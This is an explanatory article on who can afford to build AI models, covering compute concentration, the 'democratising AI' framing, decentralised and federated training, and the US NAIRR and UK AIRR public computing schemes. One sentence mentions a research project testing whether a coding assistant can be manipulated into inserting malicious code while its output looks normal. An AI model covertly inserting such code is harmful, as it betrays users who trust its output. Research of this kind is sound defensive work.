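# Shared computing and federated AI research as ways to widen who can build AI

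## What it takes to build an AI model, and what wider access could mean

Shared computing and federated AI research are ways to let more people build artificial intelligence (AI) models. Building a capable model takes specialised chips, a great deal of data, skilled staff and money, and few organisations have enough of all four. In response, governments have paid for computers that researchers can apply to use. Start-ups and volunteers connect machines over the internet to train a single model. Hospitals and other holders of sensitive records use federated learning, in which each party keeps its data on its own systems and exchanges only updates to a shared model. Advocates call all of this "democratising AI", a phrase with several meanings that sometimes conflict.

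### Chips, data, staff and stages

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. Doing this over trillions of tokens requires chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Most developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 has become a common reference point for comparing computing power. The field uses "compute" to mean the computing power that goes into training or running a model.

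In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model learns from a broad body of text. Fine-tuning then uses far less data to adapt the model to a task or a style of answering. Running the model also takes chips, for as long as people use it.

Developers seldom publish how much computing each stage of training took. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a 32-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built with several universities. The team used 1,024 H100 GPUs for about 56 days. Pre-training took roughly 47 of those days, most of them on the main body of 5.5 trillion tokens and the last few on a smaller set rich in mathematics and code and on long documents. Fine-tuning took about nine days, partly because the team ran each step several times with different settings. At two dollars per GPU-hour, this comes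 to $2.75 million.

That price covers only the chip time for a recipe the team had already worked out. It excludes the experiments behind the recipe, salaries (67 people signed the paper), and the data work. The team assembled a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, wrote software to remove duplicates at that scale, and converted a large collection of academic PDFs into plain text. The resulting model was still well short of the frontier, the small group of most capable models at a given time.

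### How to measure a training run

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb that remains in common use:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. To make a prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that depends on the length of text the model considers at once, because that term is a small fraction of the total in large models. They also left out the parameters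 that convert tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the same factor of six whether or not it counts those parameters.

At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. An A100, the generation of data-centre GPU before the H100, performs at most about 310 trillion operations a second, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Four A100s running constantly at that speed would need about 560 days, if the model fitted in their memory. This is a small run by the standards of the largest models of late 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4. The research group Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), puts runs of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP at about a thousandth of the compute used for those models.

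Fine-tuning is within reach of many more people because it takes far less computation. By the same arithmetic, adapting that 10-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the original run, or under an hour and a half on the same four chips at full speed. Running the model needs only the forward step, which takes two operations per parameter per token. Users would have to put three trillion tokens through it before running it had taken as much computation as training it.

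Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rival that could afford only the final run would therefore still lack most of OpenAI's compute.

Large increases in compute also bring only small improvements in a model. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Someone trying to close a capability gap with compute alone therefore needs several times as much of it, and a modest increase does very little.

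### Who holds the compute

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute that chipmakers have sold since 2022.

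OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on and rent it from cloud companies. When counting ownership, Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the companies that own them. Counting chips by who uses them also shows concentration. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the world total. The median estimates range from 615,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. The uncertainty is wide, especially for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5 million.

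In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the performance of AI supercomputers rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15. Universities can also rent computing power from the cloud, so what they could use has fallen less than what they own, but few of them rent. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, and 85 percent had no cloud budget. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two-thirds rated their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and 41 percent had no way to run a job across several machines. One respondent, at a liberal arts college, had four gaming-grade GPUs in a desktop.

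Fifty volunteers recruited through social media and academic chat groups are a weak sample, and the data are now more than two years old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on them in November 2026. Studies of published papers support the same conclusion. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined work from 2022 to 2024 on the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined leading conferences on language research, and found that 35.9 percent of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used one or two, while 11.7 percent used nine or more. Both sets of papers mix academic and industry authors, and both probably understate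 the hardware used. When Hao and colleagues asked first authors directly, 46 percent reported using more GPUs than their papers stated.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated, from timed training steps, that four A100 GPUs could reproduce the pre-training of Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, in 18 days. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days. Pre-training on university hardware therefore becomes impractical somewhere around the low billions of parameters, and most academics must study behaviour that appears only in larger models by using models that others have trained.

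Epoch AI keeps a list of notable AI models, chosen for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for citations. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025 (91.6 percent), industry and academia together produced five, other bodies produced two, and academia alone produced one. The list is hand-picked, and models that cost a lot to build tend to attract the attention that gets a model onto it. But industry's lead over academia is large enough that it would remain even if the list had a good deal of such bias.

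Judged by citations, the compute shortage holds research back less than the hardware figures might suggest. For 2020 to 2023, Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84 to 90 percent of reported capability but only 27 to 32 percent of citations. Papers with ten times the hardware ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. In an earlier survey of more than four hundred AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), more respondents named talent than compute as the tighter limit on their projects. Neither finding settles how much the shortage limits research, because a study of published papers leaves out the experiments that nobody could afford to start. Most of the academics in the Khandelwal survey said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware.

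Universities also differ widely in research funding, which complicates the contrast between academia and industry. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile of doctorate-granting computing departments in the United States recently rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. A programme intended to help academia as a whole may mostly help the departments that already write the best grant applications.

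### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that AI companies and commentators mean by the phrase. Democratising use means letting many people work with AI, through cheap or free products that take little training to use. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build models. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, for instance through taxation or binding promises from companies to give away windfall gains. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI, including whether to build or release a given system at all. Later writers often broaden the third kind from profits to benefits in general, as *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) does in its summary of the scheme.

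The four kinds of democratisation don't always occur together. A free chatbot with a billion users democratises use, but one company still makes every decision about its design. More democratic governance can also make use less democratic. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery. Few people would gain much from direct access to such a tool, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins. After deliberating, the public might restrict the tool to licensed laboratories and share out the medicines.

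Seger and colleagues conclude from this that wider access has no value in itself. It is good when the people it affects would want it, and only a fair decision process can establish whether they would, so governance takes precedence over the other three. They suggest using the term "broad accessibility" when the meaning is just "available to everyone".

The argument is sound as a point about terminology but harder to apply. No body can give a worldwide public a binding vote on a model's release, democratic institutions stop at national borders, and the volunteers who turn up to consultations mainly represent themselves, as Seger and colleagues concede. They put more hope in assemblies chosen by lot. Until some such process has authority, a company, a government agency or a group of enthusiasts will set the terms of access in most cases.

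### Four kinds of access to building

Shared computing, pooled training and federated learning mainly concern AI development, but that category is too broad because people can help build a model in very different ways.

The cheapest way to build an AI model is to download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may obtain, run and modify, and fine-tune it. Most academic work on large models starts from a model somebody else built. Hao and colleagues classed only 13 percent of the papers they reviewed as concerned with pre-training. The rest mostly adapted existing models or studied them in use, and Meta's open-weight Llama family appeared more often than any other. People who download a model can decide what to do with it, and the developer cannot easily take it back. But they also inherit every choice made in building it, often without being able to inspect those choices. According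 to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies that may stop publishing weights at any time.

An allocation is a grant of computing time, usually awarded after review of a proposal. The holder can build a model from scratch and choose its data, design and purpose, but the size of the grant limits how much computing they can use. Allen and Taufer point out that proposals take staff time whether or not they succeed, and that universities differ greatly in how much help they can give applicants.

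Contributors to a shared training run supply machines, data or labour to train a model with others. The model can be larger than any one contributor could train alone, or can draw on more varied data. Contributing does not in itself give them a say in the model's design.

Controlling the result covers the remaining decisions: what to train on, when to stop, whether to publish the weights, who may use the model and on what terms. Whoever controls a model need not own the hardware it was trained on. OpenAI decides what happens to its models, though it trains them almost entirely on other companies' chips. Control is also different from democratic governance. A student who trains a small model alone controls it completely, without giving anyone else a say.

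### Distributed, decentralised and federated training

Policy writers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue for distinguishing between them. "Distributed" once meant only that training used several GPUs, but that sense is no longer useful because it now applies to every large model. Kryś and colleagues reserve the term for training at several distant sites under one coordinating organisation, which is how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. Companies usually split training this way because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. The largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households.

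One group of researchers defines decentralised training as training that uses computing power contributed by a community and has no central coordinator. They classify training by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. One party in one place is centralised training, one party in many places is distributed, and many parties in many places is decentralised. They know of no example of many parties training a model together in one place.

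The grid and the definition use slightly different criteria. The grid sorts runs by who supplies the machines, while the definition also requires that nobody be in charge. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol had fully achieved this by 2025. A single server might still merge everyone's work, or a single organisation might still assign tasks and admit members. Since a strict reading would have excluded every existing run, it is more practical to call a run decentralised when independent parties contribute the computers over the internet, and to ask separately how much central coordination remains.

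Distributed and decentralised training can use the same techniques for working over slow connections, but distributed training mainly helps the largest companies get around limits on power and land. Kryś and colleagues expect it to reinforce those companies' lead. Only decentralised training brings in new participants, so progress in linking faraway computers is not by itself evidence that the number of AI builders is growing.

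Federated learning differs from both in its purpose, which is to use data that cannot be moved. In the standard method, federated averaging, each participant trains a full copy of the model on its own records, and the copies are then averaged into one. A decentralised run can also use this averaging step, and the two categories overlap where independent owners contribute both machines and private data. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether one participant could replace another. In a typical decentralised run, any sufficiently fast machine can take over a batch of text from one that drops out, but if a hospital leaves a federation, no other participant can supply its patients' records.

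Federated averaging also limits who can join, because each member needs hardware that can hold and train the entire model. Toth and Oprisa (2026) stress this drawback in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, where they present their own start-up's alternative, which gives each machine only a slice of the model. They stand to gain from the comparison, but the basic method does have this constraint.

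### Three cases

Suppose a doctoral student wins 10,000 hours of A100 time on a publicly funded machine. At full rated speed, that is about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under a fifth of the compute in the 10-billion-parameter example and enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on roughly 1.8 trillion tokens. One operator runs the machine at one site, so the training is neither distributed nor decentralised. The student chooses the data and the design and, subject to the terms of the grant, decides what happens to the model. The student has full development access at a small scale until the hours run out, but no influence over how the review panel allocates the rest of the machine's time.

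A hospital in a federation might have a single server and ten years of scans. Ownership of the machines is decentralised, but a coordinating office probably sends out the model, collects the updates and sets the timetable. The hospital controls its records and can refuse to take part. If it joins, it will normally receive a model trained on data from many more patients than its own. The members' agreement determines whether the hospital can also change the design, veto a commercial licence or see how the model performs at other hospitals.

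The company that lends GPUs to a run it does not direct is the hardest of the three to classify. If its chips are the only ones in use, it is a cloud provider, much as Amazon is when it rents chips to Anthropic. If dozens of other owners also lend chips, the run counts as decentralised by ownership, even if a start-up chooses the data, writes the code and decides who joins. The strict definition of Kryś and colleagues would exclude a run controlled in that way. Either way, the company has contributed to a shared run and controls only when to withdraw its machines. If the organisers publish the weights, it can download them like anyone else. If they keep the weights private, it gets only the fee or tokens it accepted for the loan.

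## Publicly funded computing for researchers

A government that wants more people to train AI models can build a supercomputer and give away time on it, buy time in commercial data centres, or persuade companies to donate time. In each case, somebody has to choose who receives an allocation, which is usually measured in GPU-hours. The United States began by pooling machines that universities and national laboratories already had and added donations from technology companies, while the United Kingdom bought new machines.

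### How a researcher gets time

The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. The project must have an AI component, and everyone on it must work in the United States for an eligible organisation, typically a university or non-profit. Some companies also qualify. Citizenship affects access to only a few of the machines.

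A researcher can submit a proposal of under three pages at any time. At least two reviewers assess it in a round held about once a month. They check that the project fits the programme's priorities, the method is feasible, the team has the right experience and could start at once, and the estimate of GPU-hours is sound. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources then matches successful projects to machines, and may grant less than the applicant requested. Applicants get a decision within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

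Users have twelve months to use their computing hours and must make their research products openly available. NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for an early round gave them six months. Researchers who ask only for government-funded machines can hide their proposals from the companies on the matching committee, which is useful if they plan to study one of those companies' products.

Dahan and colleagues warn that applicants commonly fail to show that their team has worked at a similar scale before. Newcomers without a large machine have usually had no chance to do such work. To help with this, NAIRR now offers a start-up allocation of up to three months on a single machine. Applicants fill in an online form, with an optional one-page document, and reviewers answer within two weeks. Teams can use the time to test their code and measure how long it takes to run, then use those figures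 in a full proposal.

Some users also get help from staff. In June 2025 NSF gave extra money to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which used it to assign an AI specialist to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine. Teachers who want computing for a class get less help, and NAIRR expects the instructor or a teaching assistant to handle most of the students' technical problems.

### NAIRR, from pilot to permanent programme

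In 2020 Congress called for a task force to study whether a national research resource was feasible. The task force had twelve technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations, and finished its work in April 2023. That October President Biden issued an executive order directing NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, and the pilot opened in January 2024.

In its first two years, NAIRR supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, in every state, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900, which includes educators.

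Much of what these users received came from 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. NSF publishes what each of them promised, and the offers vary widely in size. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), published by the cloud company Voltage Park, describes the company's contribution of one million H100-hours. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic offered model access to ten researchers working on climate change. Most federal agencies gave software, advice or datasets such as the Department of Agriculture's farm census. The Department of Energy also gave time on its Summit supercomputer.

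CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* (2024) puts the combined capacity of the pilot's first machines at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly the same as 5,000 H100s. But most of the machines also served other sciences, and NAIRR projects had only a share of the time. CSET calculated that the hours projects had received by mid-2024 amounted to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, on the generous assumption that every chip ran at full speed. The machines together could have done that much work in ten days. That total would have been enough for a single developer to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, and it was shared among many projects.

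The pool was also about to shrink, because Summit accounted for 87.5 percent of the capacity and its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024, nine months after the pilot began. Dahan and colleagues' January 2026 list of federally supported machines does not include Summit. It includes 1,360 H100-generation chips across five sites and several hundred older A100s. Nvidia's cloud service, Amazon Web Services and Google's cloud were "on pause". A programme that relies on ageing government machines and corporate gifts can lose much of its capacity even if nobody cuts its budget.

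Voltage Park's donation of a million H100-hours, used at full speed, is about as much computation as everything CSET counted in the NAIRR pilot's first months. At the two dollars an hour that the Olmo 3 team assumed, it would cost $2 million. One mid-sized company could therefore match NAIRR's early contribution in raw computing. NAIRR did more by giving hundreds of groups one place to apply.

A modest grant can support most of the projects that NSF highlights. A team at Cornell built a simulated environment in which AI models try to tie and untie knots, and found that the models did worse as the knots became more complex. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether someone could manipulate a coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output looked normal. A group working on farm pests had the largest training set of these projects, more than 134 million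 captioned images. None of these projects involves building a general-purpose model to compete with those of the large companies.

The pilot would have expired in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but NSF is making it permanent. In September 2026 NSF established the NAIRR Operations Center, with $35 million over five years for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch lists the centre's tasks as coordinating suppliers, running a single national portal, training and supporting users, and moving functions over from the pilot. The list doesn't include buying computers, so the centre can use its $7 million a year to make the existing supply much easier to use, but the computers still have to come from elsewhere.

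### Regional hubs and who pays for the chips

NSF hopes the states will provide some of it. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, each a partnership of state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies. The first proposals were due on 4 November, and NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) sets another deadline every November.

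The partners must pay for all new computing, data and AI resources themselves, according to the programme summary reproduced in the grants database Granted AI. NSF's $100 million is for coordinating the partnership, training technical staff, and helping faculty learn to teach and use AI for science. NJIT's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* lists an expected ten awards in each cycle. If the first ten recipients shared the full $100 million, each would get $10 million.

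A project in Utah gives an idea of how much money the partners would have to find. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes a $50 million, five-year partnership between the state, the University of Utah, a family foundation, the computer maker HPE and Nvidia. It provides a machine with 264 H200s, chips that calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory. Even if every chip ran constantly for five years, the partnership would be paying over four dollars per GPU-hour, about twice the rental price assumed for Olmo 3. The $50 million covers more than the chips, so the two prices are not directly comparable. Still, $10 million would cover only a fifth of the Utah budget, even if NSF allowed hubs to spend it on hardware.

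Utah had a willing state government and a wealthy family foundation. A poorer state may have neither, and could lose out under a programme that requires partners to bring their own computers. The rules do stop a rich state from winning more than one award. According to WVU's *NSF 26-513*, NSF will make only one award per state or multi-state region, and an institution can take part in only one proposal. A small university could miss its chance by joining a bid that fails.

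### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK put most of its first investment into two machines. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened with Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia H100-generation chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Isambard-AI alone has four times as many H100-class chips as the five American machines on NAIRR's January 2026 list. Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026) puts the cost of the first stage at £250 million, while the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) puts it at £300 million. Officials expect to have spent about £350 million on the two machines by 2030. The government's current page for the scheme, *AI Research Resource*, names a machine called Zenith at Cambridge in place of Dawn.

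Time on AIRR is free, and all projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets out three routes:

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing code, from universities, companies or other bodies | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
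| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |

The Innovator round closed in January 2026. Gateway and Rapid Access have no closing date, and the government plans further routes for larger projects.

The scheme divides a very large computer into small shares, and these awards are less generous than they look. Ten thousand GPU-hours over three months is enough to run between four and five GPUs continuously. The typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could already use four, though often older and slower ones. Even the largest Innovator award averages 34 GPUs over six months, or 0.6 percent of Isambard-AI. However, users can run hundreds of chips at once for a short time, which no desktop machine allows, and for many experiments this is the main attraction.

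In January 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, with an extra £1 billion. If £250 million bought the original capacity, the extra £1 billion has to buy nineteen times as much, so each pound must buy almost five times as much computing as before. Chips improve quickly enough to make that conceivable over five years, especially if officials count the low-precision arithmetic that newer chips do especially well. Part of the expansion will come from rented computers, and UKRI, the UK's largest public funder of research, has up to £250 million to provide researchers with cloud computing.

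### What the British evaluation found

In February 2025 the government hired the consultancy London Economics for £265,224 to evaluate AIRR. According to the notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the evaluators had to judge whether the programme had led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI and safer AI. The government published the consultancy's initial evaluation in November 2026.

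The findings Salmon summarises are very favourable. The evaluators called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. The vast majority of users who answered a survey thought access was worth the time and resources it took to get. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

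The project count is reliable, and so is the evidence that users found the service worth the effort. The two-fifths figure is much weaker evidence of what the public money achieved. It comes from people who won free computing time and may want more, and each of them decided what counted as an innovation. There is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of them would have produced the same result on rented chips, on their university's own cluster, or six months later. The survey also misses people who never applied because they had not heard of the scheme or could not write the proposal, and they would be the most useful people to ask about a policy meant to widen access.

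A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won time with applicants who narrowly missed out, or would choose by lottery among proposals of similar quality. Neither design was much use in the first phase, because AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand. Capacity is now getting tighter. The government's venture fund, Sovereign AI, gives start-ups computing time as well as money, and the evaluators write that demand indicators are "starting to already appear constrained by system capacity". Once the scheme has to turn good proposals away, it will be able to use these designs to measure the effect of the computing time it provides.

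A companion report on the UK's overall spending on AI computing estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public money. By December 2025 the government had paid London Economics £214,422.50 to develop a method for quantifying such benefits, according to a second notice on Contracts Finder (2025). Any such ratio depends on how much of the benefit would have arisen without public spending. If half would have, the true return is £3. The user survey cannot show what that fraction is, so the six-to-one ratio is best read as the result of a model rather than a measurement.

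### How much computing does the UK need?

According to Salmon, the consultancy Technopolis estimated in another report for the government that current British demand for computing is 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and forecast that it would reach 1.1 trillion by 2031, about thirty times as much. In an earlier press release, the UK government expected demand to grow only 5.7 times by 2035.

The new figures are hard to reconcile with what is known about the supply of chips. Meeting a demand of 33 to 40 billion hours would take around four million H100s running day and night, or nearly a quarter of the world's AI compute by Stanford HAI's count. According to the University of Oxford, researchers at the Oxford Martin School estimate that the UK hosts about 4 percent of that global compute. British users also rent chips abroad, but those chips would have to meet a very large part of the demand.

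Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 percent of current demand. Fifteen percent of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, but Isambard-AI could supply only 48 million hours a year even if every chip ran constantly. The two estimates therefore cannot be measuring the same thing. The percentage may reflect where survey respondents do their computing, while the hours may come from a model of the whole economy. Multiplying the two is not a sound way to work out how large AIRR should be.

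The survey behind the study was open to anyone who used or expected to use high-performance computing for AI, and the trade body techUK circulated it in its *Call for input*. Technopolis notes that users of the national machines are probably over-represented. Even so, almost half of the respondents used local or private clusters, and among academics the national machines provided just under a third of all usage. Forecasts based on what users expect to need also tend to be too high when the product is free.

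Technopolis also counted mentions of AI in five years of research publications. Mentions grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent. They probably started from a low base, and a historian who refers to AI may not need GPUs. But the finding suggests that future applicants will include many people with no background in computing, who will need more help than physicists do.

### Other ways to organise it

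The European Union's AI Factories resemble the British model. They combine supercomputers, which the EU and its member states fund jointly, with training and advice, and they aim much of this at start-ups and smaller companies. In India, researchers and start-ups instead rent GPUs from approved private providers, and the government pays part of the bill. This avoids the long wait for a new machine. Paying the rest gives users a reason not to request more than they need, but it also excludes those who cannot afford it.

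The American National Research Platform, which UC San Diego leads with NSF support, pools machines at many universities. Pooling works because research groups seldom use their own computers all the time. The University of Utah does the same on a smaller scale. According to Atkins and colleagues, it gives guests access to about 400 GPUs on machines owned by individual groups. Such pools make better use of existing chips. But they depend on owners who are willing to share, and guests can rarely count on a large block of chips for weeks at a time.

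All these schemes send a good deal of public money to the companies that already dominate the market. Nvidia made the chips in Isambard-AI and in Utah's new machine, and a researcher who spends a year on donated cloud credits learns to work on the donor's platform. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that public computing may subsidise incumbent companies, and recommends protecting national strategies from industry lobbying. The schemes still help students who would otherwise have no chips, but they widen access to computing without making its supply less concentrated.

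### What an allocation can train

Suppose a researcher receives 1,000 H100-hours. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on paper, but in real training runs the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of the rated speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run job, the grant provides

1,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

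A common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computing is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. Setting this equal to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP gives a model of about 3.4 billion parameters trained on 69 billion tokens. Because N is squared, ten times the hours allow only about three times the parameters. The table applies the same calculation to larger amounts of time, treating every GPU-hour as an H100-hour.

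| Computing time | H100-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters at 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant in the example | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.4 billion |
| Largest UK Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 11 billion |
| Largest UK Innovator award | 150,000 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 42 billion |
| Voltage Park's whole donation to NAIRR | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | 109 billion |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 6.8 × 10^25 | 750 billion |

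The figures in the last column are upper limits, because they leave no computing time for failed runs or for experiments to choose settings. A researcher who uses three-quarters of the grant on those can train a final model only half as large. Developers also now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less computing to run afterwards. Olmo 3's main training stage used about 170 tokens per parameter. The whole project took nearly 1.4 million H100-hours, nine times the largest Innovator award.

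The largest training runs of late 2025 used between 6 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's comparison. Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public computer, would need a year with no other users to reach the bottom of that range. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025, OpenAI could do a year of Isambard-AI's computing in little more than a day. A twentyfold expansion would bring AIRR to less than 1 percent of the world's present AI compute, and the world total will have grown by 2030. Public machines also fall behind quickly. Isambard-AI ranked eleventh in the world in November 2025 and fifteenth a year later, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

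The same grant goes much further for work on existing models. Its 1,000 hours are enough for more than 200 fine-tuning runs, each adapting a 10-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. With that many runs, researchers can compare methods properly and repeat experiments, steps that a group with four GPUs often has to skip. Public schemes at their current size can do a lot for people who adapt, test and study the inner workings of models, but very little for anyone who hopes to build a rival to the largest ones.

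### Was computing the real shortage?

AIRR's first phase gives some reason to doubt that a lack of chips was the only thing holding British researchers back. If it had been, one would expect a long queue, but the government offered free time on one of the fastest machines in the world and had enough for everyone who asked. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the caps on each award probably kept demand down and a new service takes time to become known. But it fits the earlier CSET survey, in which more AI researchers named talent than computing as the bigger limit on their projects.

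NSF's grants for the Operations Center and the hubs go largely to coordination, training and support, and the Pittsburgh centre needed extra money to give each project a specialist. The University of Utah's computing centre has 45 staff, students and interns for more than 2,000 users and collaborators. At that ratio, most people have to solve their own problems, and the groups that manage best already include someone who knows how to run a job across many machines.

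Software differences make some of this computing power harder to use than the totals suggest. Most AI researchers write code for Nvidia chips, but Dawn had Intel chips, and NAIRR's list includes machines from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, each with its own tools. CSET points out that the unusual designs of many supercomputers also make it harder to scale up AI work on them. Moving a project to an unfamiliar machine can use up weeks of a three-month allocation.

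An allocation doesn't pay salaries either, so a group that loses its grant may keep its GPU-hours but have nobody left to use them. Starting in April 2025, NSF cancelled many research grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity. Government Executive reports that some of them concerned deepfake detection and other AI topics.

Projects differ in what they need most. Researchers who want to pre-train a model with tens of billions of parameters lack chips, and teaching or advice can't make up for that. Many more researchers fine-tune or evaluate models, and for them a few thousand hours of computing time with help from a competent engineer would probably be more useful than a far larger allocation alone. In medicine, the obstacle is often the data. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead a separate part of the programme, NAIRR Secure, to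 explore protected environments for sensitive records. Such an environment helps only if hospitals are allowed to send their records there, and many are not.

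## Federated learning: training on data that stay with their owners

Free computing time is of little use to a researcher who may not copy the training data. Privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union restrict how hospitals share scans and patient notes. Banks will not show their fraud records to competitors, and some governments restrict the export of health or tax records. Federated learning works around these limits by sending the model to where the data are stored.

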